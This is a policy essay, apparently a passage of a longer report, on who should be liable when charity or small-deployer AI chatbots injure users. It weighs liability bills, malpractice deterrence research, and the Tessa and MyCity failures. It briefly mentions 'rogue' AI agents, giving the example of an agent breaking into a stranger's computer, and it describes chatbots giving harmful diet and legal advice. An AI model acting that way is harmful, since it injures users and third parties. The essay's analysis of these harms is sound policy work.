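The simplest way to make someone else pay is to hold the developer liable. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but that few precedents settle whether developers or deployers should pay for harm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best assured if "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). New York's amended chatbot bill does the opposite and exempts developers that only license their technology.

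The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted two model state bills that treat charities very differently. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, borrowing the rule for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The thresholds are 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. They resemble those in SB 3444 but have the opposite effect. The act exempts deployers and accredited universities unless they are affiliated with the developer.

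That exemption protects a charity less than it seems to, because it covers only claims under the ARCH Act. A single patient's insulin overdose isn't a catastrophe under the Act, so she would sue the charity for negligence, as she can now. The bill counts injuries together over twelve months across all of a developer's models, so in principle her overdose could be one of the 500 injuries that make a catastrophe, but she would have to identify the rest. The bill also voids contracts that make others cover the developer's liability, but only for liability under the Act. A charity that has promised to cover the developer's losses in ordinary injury suits would still have to do so.

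The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* covers everyday injuries and doesn't exempt deployers or universities. It defines frontier models as products and treats their harmful output as the model's product too, which would end the dispute in *Garcia* over design and expression. The developer counts as the manufacturer even if the charity wrote the chatbot's instructions and supplied its leaflets, because ordinary customization doesn't shift responsibility. But every deployer whose conduct helped cause the harm is jointly and severally liable, and the bill explicitly covers government bodies.

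Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the full damages from any one liable defendant. If a patient suffers a $200,000 injury and the court assigns 10% of the responsibility to the charity, she could still collect the full amount from the charity, which would then have to pursue the developer for $180,000. She would normally prefer to collect from a large company, but the rule hurts the charity most when the developer is bankrupt or abroad.

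A careless definition in the product bill creates a worse problem for the volunteer. The ARCH Act defines a frontier developer as someone who ran a very large training run *and* develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The product bill joins the same two conditions with "or". The volunteer never trained anything large, but she maintains and controls the copy of the open-weight model on her server. If that model is capable enough to cause severe psychological harm, she is a manufacturer under a literal reading of the bill. The drafters surely didn't intend this, and changing "or" to "and" would fix it.

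The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* is more useful to small deployers. It directs claims over defective design and missing warnings mainly at developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that a deployer can ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer is available and solvent. The charity could then leave before the expensive stages of the lawsuit, and the patient would still have a defendant who can pay. A deployer that misuses a system or modifies it without permission remains liable. The volunteer would benefit less if her model's developer is a foreign company that doesn't answer American lawsuits.

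Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, is at an earlier stage. She released a discussion draft on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that AI agents cause. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The typical case is an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer. A patient who follows the advice of a charity's chatbot is a user, not a third party, so the draft may do little for her.

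### Would developers still serve charities?

A developer that has to pay for harm caused by a charity's chatbot may raise its price or refuse to serve the charity. Even with good safeguards, the hypothetical charity's chatbot causes one $200,000 harm a year, or $2 for each of its 100,000 conversations. If a strictly liable developer charged the charity that amount, the charity would close with the same $150,000 shortfall as if it were strictly liable itself.

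The result changes if the developer spreads the cost across all of its customers. Divided among 10 million subscribers, $200,000 is two cents each. Large companies can do this, which is a good reason to hold them liable, but the law can't make them want to. A developer would probably lose money on a charity that pays $3,600 a year for a chatbot and brings an expected $200,000 in claims, so it could decline the charity's business or enforce the ban on medical uses that may already be in its contract. Both of the institute's bills void clauses that shift the developer's liability to others, but neither requires a developer to sell to anyone.

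The vaccine episode is evidence that manufacturers leave a market when liability outgrows sales. It probably overstates the risk that AI developers would leave the market as a whole, because the largest earn far more from chatbots than they are likely to lose in lawsuits over them. It may not overstate the risk that they would stop serving charities, which are a small part of that market. Since a developer's likely response depends on what it earns from each charity, a drafter could limit the developer's strict liability for free and discounted access and let public insurance cover the rest.

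Open-weight models pose a different problem because their developers can't choose who uses them. The ARCH Act would hold a developer strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of its released weights for five years. A company might stop publishing weights in response, which would leave the volunteer with older models or models from foreign developers beyond the reach of American courts.

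## Testing whether protection makes deployers less careful

Immunity and a lower standard of care may leave an injured user with nobody who can pay her, whereas public insurance and developer liability both leave her with somebody who can. Opponents of immunity and a lower standard of care also expect these protections to cause more injuries, because a deployer that no longer fears a lawsuit has less reason to be careful. Researchers have tested versions of that prediction on doctors and volunteers.

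### The case against carve-outs

Tort law is supposed to provide accountability, deterrence and compensation. *Removing Torts* (2025), an article on when an industry deserves immunity, proposes that legislators weigh the effect of immunity on all three. Opponents of exemptions have a good argument on each.

The deterrence argument is that liability gives deployers a reason to spend money on care. The hypothetical diabetes charity spends $100,000 a year on testing and a nurse. Without the threat of damages, its board will weigh that $100,000 against things its funders can see, such as a Spanish version of the chatbot. If the board drops the safeguards, users suffer another $600,000 of harm a year.

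The compensation argument is that injured people should not subsidize a charity. Without safeguards, the chatbot hurts four people a year, and under immunity each of them bears a $200,000 loss. Spread over all 100,000 conversations, those losses would come to $8 per conversation. If the public wants the service, donors or taxpayers should pay for its injuries as they pay for its other operating costs.

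Accountability matters because a wrong insulin dose does the same damage whether or not the patient paid for the advice. People who rely on a free tool often can't afford a doctor who might catch the mistake, and have less money to fall back on. Courts abandoned charitable immunity partly for reasons like these.

The compensation argument goes further than many of its supporters may intend. Even with safeguards, the charity's chatbot hurts one person a year, and that person recovers nothing under negligence law because the charity was careful. Anyone who thinks the injured should never subsidize a charity ought to prefer strict liability or public insurance to the present law. The deterrence argument depends on whether the threat of a lawsuit is what keeps safeguards in place, which researchers can study.

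### Deployers with too little to lose

A lawsuit deters only people who have something to lose. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed defendants who can't pay all the damages a court orders. In his example, a man with $30,000 treats an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000, since he can't lose more than he has. He therefore takes too little care, and may take up risky activities that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the damage. He is also less likely to buy insurance, because 70% of the premium for full coverage would go toward the $70,000 he could never be made to pay.

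The problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful person isn't liable under a negligence rule. Suppose the volunteer with the counselling tool can spend $5,000 on safeguards that cut the yearly chance of a $200,000 injury from 10% to 2.5%. The safeguards prevent $15,000 of expected harm, so she ought to buy them. But if she owns only $20,000, skipping them costs her an expected $2,000 a year at most. Under negligence, she would need to own $50,000 before buying them was in her financial interest. Under strict liability, she would need about $67,000, because she could still lose everything if the safeguards failed.

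The charity has a similar problem. It has $150,000 left from its grants after running costs, so a plaintiff could take roughly that much at most. Law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reports in Jotwell that only around 2% of patients injured by negligence ever sue. If the charity's users sued that rarely, skipping the $100,000 safeguards would carry about an 8% chance of a lawsuit each year and an expected loss of about $12,000. Roughly a quarter of injured users would have to sue and win before the safeguards paid for themselves.

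Liability protection is most likely to weaken care among the organizations that need protection least. A charity with few assets that buys safeguards today probably does so for reasons other than liability, such as conscience or its funders' expectations, and immunity would not remove those reasons. Immunity would reduce deterrence more at a university hospital, which has a large endowment at stake and can afford safeguards anyway.

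A legislature could require every deployer to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can keep out poor organizations that do valuable work. Compulsory insurance tends to improve care only when the insurer can see how careful its client is. An insurer can easily check whether a charity has installed a filter on dosage questions, but not whether the nurse reads the transcripts carefully.

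### Hospitals in states that capped damages

The best-known evidence that weaker liability leads to more injuries comes from malpractice law. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped damages for pain and suffering and other noneconomic losses. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared hospitals in those states with hospitals in 26 states that adopted no cap during the period. According to Engstrom's review of their working paper, many kinds of preventable injury rose by 10% to 15% in the states with caps.

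The increase built up gradually, and deaths didn't visibly rise. Zabinski and Black counted injuries with indicators drawn from hospital billing records, which miss many mistakes. They also acknowledged that some other change in health care could have caused the pattern in those five states. The final version still links caps to more preventable injuries, according to the summary in *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022) from AHRQ, the federal health research agency that developed the indicators. In a report on California's cap, the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) used a similar figure of 16% and counted the extra injuries against the savings from fewer and smaller claims.

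Most other research is less alarming. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps generally reduce malpractice claims and don't harm patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association supported the review, and hospitals have an interest in caps, but its tables include the unfavorable results. Among the stronger studies of care outside childbirth, two linked caps to fewer accidental deaths, and several detected no change in measures such as deaths after hospitalization. Another found more deaths from medical complications, and Zabinski and Black found more non-fatal injuries.

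A study that detects no change is weak evidence that caps made no difference, as Courtemanche and Garuccio explain, because its data may be too noisy to reveal an effect. A study that can't tell a 15% rise in injuries from no rise doesn't contradict Zabinski and Black.

Using national hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and a long-running health survey, Frakes and Jena estimated in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* that the liability system plays "at most a modest role" in raising the quality of care.

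### Soldiers who can't sue

A cap only limits how much some patients can collect, whereas a safe harbor with immunity would stop them from collecting anything. The US military is a closer comparison because active-duty patients can't sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base. Their spouses and children can sue, and so can anyone the military sends to a civilian hospital.

Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used records of nearly 12 million people in the military health system from 2003 to 2013. They compared active-duty patients treated on base, who couldn't sue, with those treated off base, who could, using other patients to adjust for differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also studied places where the military closed a base hospital, which moved soldiers to care they could sue over. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports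 that, by either method, patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care, measured by spending. They also had 22% less diagnostic testing.

Death rates and hospital readmissions were no worse under military immunity. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, call their spending result "suggestive", and the summary of the earlier version says the results on health are not conclusive. Soldiers are healthier than most patients, so they may recover from a careless decision that would kill an older person. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, a later study by Frakes and Gruber found more cesarean sections under military immunity but no effect on a range of birth outcomes.

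If the result is right, some of the care that doctors provide for fear of lawsuits does patients no good. The vague answers and reflexive referrals that Miers and Yeh complain about may be the chatbot equivalent. Cutting back on those would do users little harm, but cutting back on insulin tests could harm them seriously, and neither study lets us predict which kind of care a protected charity would cut.

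### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Frakes and Gruber looked mainly at deaths and readmissions, while Zabinski and Black found their effect in injuries that are rarely fatal. Zabinski and Black also saw care decline slowly, so a study that stops a year or two after a reform could miss the decline.

Doctors also get a very weak signal from lawsuits. Few injured patients sue, and Engstrom reports that one in six valid claims receives no payment. Insurance usually covers the claims that are paid, and a doctor's premium rarely depends on her own record. Some evidence suggests that doctors respond more to perceived legal risk than to actual risk. If so, the effect of a reform may depend on how much publicity it gets.

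Most of the differences between a hospital and a charity's chatbot make the charity case more worrying. A military doctor who can't be sued still has a license, professional training and superiors who review her work. A charity's volunteer programmer may have none of these. A careless doctor also hurts one patient at a time, while one untested instruction to a chatbot can affect every conversation about insulin until somebody notices.

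The charity also has a stronger financial incentive than a hospital doctor to become less careful. When a doctor orders an unnecessary scan, an insurer or the government usually pays for it, so she saves nothing by becoming less cautious. The charity pays for safeguards out of its own grants, and they take up more than a fifth of its $450,000.

On the other hand, a chatbot's carelessness is easier to prove because, as Gringras notes, it leaves a transcript. If that led a larger share of injured users to sue than the 2% in medicine, liability would deter charities more than it deters doctors, and removing it would do more damage. These differences make the malpractice figure of 10% to 15% a poor forecast for chatbots, though it is a useful check on the invented example, in which harm quadruples.

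### Immunity and volunteering

The volunteer laws also let researchers test the opposing claim that protection brings in people who would otherwise stay away. *Letting Good Deeds Go Unpunished* (Horwitz and Mead, 2009) compared states that shielded volunteers from negligence claims with states that didn't, using seven national surveys from 1988 to 2001 with 19,132 respondents. After adjusting for income, education, religion and other factors, it found that volunteering was about 8.4 percentage points higher in the states with immunity.

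That result is fragile. When Horwitz and Mead allowed for differences between survey years, the effect of ordinary immunity fell to almost zero. When they compared each state with itself before and after its law, the estimate was about five points but no longer statistically significant. They fairly point out that so many states passed their laws at about the same time that it is hard to separate the laws' effects from differences between years. But the federal Volunteer Protection Act should have produced a clear jump in states that had no earlier law, and they found none.

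Horwitz and Mead also searched 40 years of written court decisions for the lawsuits that had frightened legislators, and found 60 cases against volunteers who weren't directors. Only seven, between 1978 and 2006, were straightforward negligence claims, although settled cases would not appear in the count. People may fear lawsuits that rarely happen, in which case a statute might attract volunteers by reassuring them, even though it changes little in court.

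The study measured whether people volunteered, not how careful they were once they did. Horwitz and Mead warn that immunity removes a volunteer's personal incentive to avoid accidents. They also note that it shifts claims onto the organization, which could raise the insurance bill of a charity that runs a chatbot.

Evidence on doctors gives slightly better support to the idea that protection attracts providers. Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that damage caps increased the supply of physicians in some circumstances. One study they cite found no overall increase but did find more doctors in rural areas, where shortages tend to be worst. That finding is encouraging for a safe harbor aimed at places with few other sources of help.

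### Tessa and the vendor's upgrade

Studies of incentives assume that providers know what they are choosing, but the eating-disorder charity that had to shut down its chatbot, Tessa, seems to have lost track of what the chatbot could do.

Researchers led in part by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University, built Tessa with money from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). Tessa could only choose from prewritten replies, because the team didn't think AI was ready for people with eating disorders. The company Cass ran it for free.

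In 2022, Cass added a feature to Tessa that used generative AI to compose new answers. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called the change part of a "systems upgrade" and told NPR that NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity about the change and that it would never have agreed to it, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

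One warning came in October 2022, when the head of another eating-disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. The wording soon disappeared, but Rauws and Fitzsimmons-Craft still disagree about who wrote it. Rauws says NEDA reported a second bad answer in early 2023, this time from the generative feature. Thompson says she doesn't know which incident he means.

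On March 31, 2023, NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, and offer the chatbot Tessa as an automated resource. In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had suffered from an eating disorder, tried the chatbot. It told her that she could lose one or two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Such advice is common for dieters but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it her screenshots and less than a week after its plan to replace the helpline became news. Morris (2023) gives this sequence in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*.

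NEDA had no immunity, and its exposure to an ordinary negligence suit didn't prevent the failure. Neither did good intentions, a specialist design team or two earlier complaints. Fear of a lawsuit can't make a board test a feature it doesn't know exists. The defibrillator law suggests upkeep conditions that would have targeted the actual mistake: notice from the vendor and new tests after each change. These conditions would also have exposed the contract dispute before anyone received diet advice.

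When NEDA closed Tessa, users could not turn to its human helpline instead, because NEDA was closing that too. Tens of thousands of people had contacted the helpline each year. NEDA pointed people to a screening tool and a map of resources, but a drafter who counts only Tessa's bad answers will miss most of what users lost.

### MyCity's twenty-two months

New York City's chatbot gave the public wrong answers for much longer. Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched it in the fall of 2023, on Microsoft's cloud platform, to help business owners find the city's rules. In 2024, two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, found that it told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and landlords they could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers. It also said shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

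The city left the chatbot running. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported in April that Adams had admitted to problems but thought the bot needed real-world experience to improve. Officials added a notice telling users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice, and later made users accept its limitations before asking anything. They improved some answers and seem to have narrowed the range of questions it would answer.

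In March 2025, the city nevertheless extended the chatbot from business questions to government services in general. That December, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still in testing and couldn't consistently give accurate answers. The wider MyCity project, which also handled childcare applications, had cost more than $100 million. The technology office rejected the auditors' findings on project management and contract oversight.

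In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and proposed cutting it as a small step toward closing a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. By February 4, the city had taken it down, with a note that the "beta test has ended", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). This came 22 months after The Markup reported that the city was keeping the faulty bot online. The reporting helped, because a member of Mamdani's transition team had read it and suggested the cut.

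MyCity's disclaimers show why disclosure shouldn't be the main condition for a safe harbor. A notice costs almost nothing and doesn't correct the wrong answers. It also can't warn the waiter who loses his tips or the tenant whose application the landlord rejects, because they never saw the chatbot. A waiver that the business owner clicked shouldn't affect their claims.

These two cases make it hard to argue that a public mission can replace testing, and they suggest that an organization may need an outsider to force a decision. They can't show how often charities and cities are careless, because well-run chatbots rarely make the news.

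### Comparing immunity, conditions and closure

Suppose the hypothetical charity faces the $150,000 bill for insurance and legal defense, which would force it to close. A legislature could do nothing, grant the charity unconditional immunity, or protect it only while it keeps its safeguards.

Under unconditional immunity, suppose the charity drops the safeguards, which lowers the net benefit from $1.4 million a year to $900,000.

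In this example, if the charity closes, 70,000 of its 100,000 yearly conversations move to a general chatbot and the other 30,000 don't happen. This is more realistic than the earlier example, in which every user switched. Each conversation that moves is worth $15, for a total of $1.05 million a year. If the general chatbot causes five serious harms a year among these users, the net benefit is only $50,000 a year. If it causes one every two years, the net benefit is $950,000 a year.

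| Rule | Net benefit if the general chatbot causes five harms a year | Net benefit if it causes one harm every two years |
|---|---|---|
| No protection, charity closes | $50,000 | $950,000 |
| Unconditional immunity, safeguards dropped | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Conditional protection, safeguards kept | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |

So unconditional immunity is far better than closure when the alternative, a general chatbot, is dangerous, and slightly worse when it is safe. The two are equally good when the chatbot causes three serious harms every four years, or about one per 93,000 conversations, compared with one per 100,000 for the careful charity. Closing a careless charity therefore helps its users only if the general chatbot is nearly as safe as a careful specialist service.

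Conditional protection does better in both columns, but the table favors it by assuming that the conditions cost nothing to meet. The charity has $50,000 to spare. If audits, paperwork and the remaining legal costs exceed that, it closes despite the protection. If they use up exactly $50,000, the net benefit falls to $1.35 million, and some charities will still find the conditions too hard to meet. If the alternative is dangerous, unconditional immunity becomes the better rule once more than about 35% of charities close because of the conditions. If the alternative is safe, conditional protection remains better however many close.

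The table also assumes that every immune charity drops its safeguards. If fewer than one in ten did so, and conditions cost each charity $50,000, unconditional immunity would be better than conditional protection. A 15% rise in harm, the top of the range in Zabinski and Black's medical study, would cost the charity's users only $30,000 a year, compared with $600,000 in the example. Immunity would then be better by about $20,000 a year, which a legislature might reasonably consider too little to justify taking away injured people's claims.

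The value of the advice could also reverse the comparison. If the advice is worth less than $11 a conversation, the careless charity does more harm than good, and immunity would keep open a service that ought to close. If all 100,000 conversations moved to a general chatbot whose advice was worth $15 each, and the chatbot caused fewer than one serious harm every two years, closing the charity's service would be better than keeping it open, even if the charity were careful.

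The general chatbot's rate of serious harm is the hardest number to obtain. Neither the *IatroBench* scores nor a count of the lawsuits against OpenAI measures how many conversations end in injury.

To be 95% confident that serious harm occurs less than once in 100,000 conversations, a researcher would have to follow about 300,000 conversations and find no serious harm. The diabetes charity would need three years to collect that many. Twenty charities of its size, pooling their injury reports, would have two million conversations a year. Those conversations would produce about 20 serious harms if the services were careful and about 80 if they were careless, a difference that a regulator could see within a year.

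## Deciding who qualifies

A statute that protects careful deployers must also define who qualifies. The diabetes charity is an easy case, but a company's free tier, a university lab funded by an AI company, and a clinic that earns a modest profit from poor patients are harder. Existing rules sort people and organizations by legal form, payment, size, purpose, or the risk of the service, and each of these criteria would misclassify some deployers if a legislature applied it to chatbots.

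| Test | A rule that uses it | Chatbot it would wrongly protect | Chatbot it would wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Volunteer Protection Act | A careless one from a rich hospital charity | A careful one from a small for-profit clinic |
| No payment | State Good Samaritan laws | The free tier of a commercial product | One from a charity that charges $2 to cover costs |
| Size | New York's RAISE Act | A careless one from a startup | A careful one from a large public hospital |
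| Purpose | EU AI Act's research exemption | A product trial that a company calls research | One that a scientist publishes with her paper |
| Risk | FDA enforcement discretion | A counselling tool that claims only to ease stress | A well-tested insulin calculator |

### A charity that controls a company, and a clinic that isn't a charity

Legal form is the easiest test to apply, because a charity can prove its status with a letter from the tax authorities. That letter shows that the organization has no owners who can take its profits. It doesn't show how rich the organization is or how carefully it runs a chatbot. For example, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was a charity when its chatbot, Tessa, gave diet advice to people seeking help with eating disorders.

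The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, and since a restructuring in October 2025 it has appointed the directors of the business that sells ChatGPT. If the foundation offered a free health chatbot built on OpenAI's models, it would pass a charity-only test, a no-payment test and probably a purpose test. An injured user would then lose her claim, even though the foundation is one of the few nonprofits that could easily pay it.

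A drafter can avoid this by counting the money of related organizations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adds together the revenues of a developer and its "affiliates", meaning anyone who controls it, is under its control or shares a controlling owner with it. The foundation couldn't then present itself as small. But the definition depends on control, so it could exclude a company that provides 90% of a charity's budget but has no seat on its board.

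A charity-only rule also excludes some providers that deserve protection. For example, two doctors might own a rural practice where most patients are on Medicaid. Their chatbot answers medication questions at night, and a nurse reads the transcripts each morning. The doctors wouldn't qualify because they earn a living from the practice, but a nonprofit hospital chain with $2 billion in reserves would, even if nobody there read the transcripts. The exclusion would matter less if the doctors' malpractice insurer agreed to cover the chatbot, which is another reason to collect insurance quotes before drafting the rule.

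### Size and the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act regulates developers of very large models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version in December 2025 and a heavily rewritten one on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act places the heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

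The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state only "to the extent" that they are engaging in academic research on AI models. A university that trained a huge model to sell would have to comply for that model. The Act also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed partnership that provides computing power to researchers, without limiting that exemption to research. California's similar law has no academic exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with*.

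A National Law Review article written before the amendment described the university exemption as conditional. The final text sets no condition on what happens to a model after the research ends, which may leave a gap. A "frontier developer" is someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a very large model. A company that commissions a university to train such a model has arguably initiated the training. But if the university trains the model on its own initiative and later licenses it to a company that sells it unchanged, the company may fall outside the definition. If the company fine-tunes the model, it probably falls inside, because the Act also counts the computing power used in the original training run.

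Few universities can afford such a model, so the gap may never matter in New York. The wording would matter much more in a safe harbor for chatbots, which almost any university can build. A drafter could copy the phrase "to the extent" and add that protection ends when the university passes the system to a business.

The exemption doesn't protect a university hospital from patients' legal claims, because a hospital that runs a chatbot on a rented model isn't a frontier developer and the Act leaves existing claims intact. Universities also aren't necessarily independent of the industry. In late 2025, a group of tech companies and academic institutions spent an estimated $17,000 to $25,000 on ads against the bill, according to Field's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (2025).

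Revenue is also a poor guide to how much harm a chatbot can do. The volunteer's counselling tool earns nothing, but it could have two million conversations a year if a popular video recommended it. A company can also put a risky product in a separate firm with low revenue, which is why the affiliate rule is worth copying.

The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, shows how loosely lawmakers can describe small organizations. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, explains that the draft would override a California law requiring AI developers of every size to publish a summary of their training data. The draft would require transparency reports only from the largest developers, sparing open-source developers, startups and "lower resourced organizations". The document doesn't define that last group, and open-source developers include some of the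 world's richest companies.

The draft wouldn't help the diabetes charity in court. It preserves common-law remedies, including product liability claims, and leaves states free to regulate how organizations deploy AI. Its override of state laws would also expire after three years.

### LAION and data laundering

The charge of "data laundering" is that a company lets a nonprofit or university take a step that would be legally risky for the company, then uses the result. Critics have made this charge against LAION, a German nonprofit association. LAION's free dataset contains 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). Stability AI, a company that had supported LAION's work, trained its image generator on LAION's data.

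In 2021, LAION downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to check that it matched its description. Kneschke sued for copyright infringement. In September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION because German law lets research organizations copy works to analyze them automatically. *What Is a 'Research Organisation' and Why It Matters* (Quintais, 2025) explains that the court considered it irrelevant that companies used LAION's dataset or that some LAION members did paid work for such companies.

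LAION won again on appeal in December 2025, this time on two grounds. According to the appeal court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), a general exception for automated analysis also applied because the agency's ban on automated access was not machine-readable. On the research exception, the court found that no private company had a decisive influence over LAION.

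At a hearing in September 2026, the Federal Court of Justice confirmed that downloading the photo counted as copying but left open whether the law allowed it, according to AFP's *Datensatz für KI-Training* (2026). The court is due to announce its decision on December 17 and may refer questions to the EU's highest court first.

The EU rule behind the German exception already guards against laundering by excluding any organization that a company decisively influences and that gives that company preferential access to its results. LAION gives everybody the same access, so a company can benefit from its work without having either influence or preferential access. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* reports that the appeal court saw commercial access as a natural consequence of publishing openly.

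I think the court was right about this, and the charge against LAION is weaker than it sounds.

 

LAION's dataset contains links and descriptions, not the photos. A company that wants to train on the photos has to download them and needs its own legal basis for doing so. LAION's research status covers only the copies LAION made, though the dataset saves the company the work of matching billions of pictures to descriptions.

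A health chatbot offers more room for abuse because testing it can injure people. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model can safely adjust insulin doses. If it ran the trial itself and four users each suffered a $200,000 injury, it could owe $800,000. Instead, it gives the diabetes charity $400,000 to offer the tool for a year under a safe harbor, and receives the transcripts. If the same injuries occur, the users can't sue the charity. If the statute also protects the company, the company saves $400,000 and the users can't recover their losses from either one.

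A drafter can keep companies from using a charity to avoid liability by protecting only the charity and leaving its funders and suppliers liable. It would also help to deny protection whenever a company gets the results before everyone else, whether or not it controls the charity. That rule needs an exception for transcripts that a vendor uses only to fix errors.

### Research as a shield

Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, argued that the AI Act's research exemption invites regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that it falls under a lighter rule without changing what it does. According to Aalborg University's *The AI Act’s Research Exemption* (2023), Colonna pointed out that modern research often involves many organizations, some public and some private, and argued that the proposed Act ignored this, leaving gaps that either kind could use to avoid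 the Act's duties.

Colonna was writing about the proposal, but the final Act still exempts systems built solely for research without clearly excluding commercial research. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company could exploit this by labeling work on a future product as research, publishing little of it, and letting data or models "leak" into its commercial projects. The paper predicts these tactics and doesn't document companies using them under the AI Act, but it gives older examples from other fields. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. In American patent law, several defendants tried to pass off profitable activities as experiments but failed.

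Japan issued its own research permits, while the patent defendants had to persuade a judge. A purpose test is therefore much easier to abuse when the people claiming the exemption decide whether they qualify.

Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) cite Colonna in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* but have nearly the opposite worry. They think the exemptions depend on an outdated distinction between commercial and noncommercial research and are so unclear that they discourage honest scientists. They argue from the Act's wording and offer no data on abandoned projects. Both worries could be correct, because a vague rule favors whoever has the best lawyers, and companies usually have better lawyers than small research institutes.

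A risk test has a similar problem, because a deployer can change the label or add a person who changes nothing. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls the second tactic a human "veneer". The charity could have a volunteer approve every answer before it reaches a patient and then claim that its software only advises a human, but a volunteer who approves 300 answers an hour makes patients no safer.

### Difficult cases

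A test for noncommercial status applied to each user separately would protect Character.AI whenever the injured user hadn't paid for its premium tier. EU law avoids this problem because free supply can still count as a commercial activity. A drafter should consider the whole business, including advertising and any sale of users' data.

**Donated model access.** A charity shouldn't lose protection because a developer gives it a free model, and the developer shouldn't gain protection by donating it. If the developer receives users' conversations and trains its commercial models on them, the charity is trading its users' data for access.

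**Paid pilots.** Suppose a startup charges a hospital $90,000 for a six-month trial that costs $70,000 to run, while a charity charges a city $60,000 for a similar trial. A ban on payment excludes both. A limit based on cost, like the one in the Emerson Act, excludes only the startup. The diabetes charity spends $4 a conversation, including safeguards, so it could charge up to $4. But costs are easy to inflate. The startup could raise its own to $90,000 by paying its parent company a license fee, so a drafter would have to exclude payments to affiliates from the cost calculation.

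**Public agencies.** Under sovereign immunity, people can't sue a state for negligence unless it has consented. States have consented to many kinds of lawsuits, usually with conditions, and the protection for cities varies by state. Texas allows some claims over a government body's use of tangible property, but its Supreme Court held in *University of Texas Medical Branch v. York* (1994) that information isn't tangible property. A Texas agency whose chatbot gives a resident the wrong deadline is therefore probably already immune, and a safe harbor would add little. In a state that has consented to these suits, a safe harbor would in effect withdraw that consent. The simplest solution is to leave public agencies under their existing law and decide separately whether a charity or company that runs a chatbot for an agency qualifies.

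If a volunteer stops reading her messages but leaves her tool running, her users are still at risk, so her safe harbor protection should lapse unless she renews it each year. If she only posted her code and somebody else runs it, that person is the deployer. She can't monitor a stranger's server, so it would be enough to require her to disclose the faults she knew about when she posted the code.

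### Service, then conduct, then form

A court or regulator should look first at the service, then at the deployer's conduct, and only then at the deployer's legal form and finances. The service test would cover help that people would struggle to replace, and exclude tasks too dangerous for a small provider, such as calculating insulin doses. A judge could often apply this test by reading the transcript of the user's conversation with the AI, before anyone spends money on evidence about how the deployer tested the system.

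The conduct test comes next because it is the part that prevents injuries. The charity and the rural clinic would both have to test their systems, have a person available to take over hard questions, and report serious harm. NEDA would probably have failed, since nobody there tested the upgraded Tessa.

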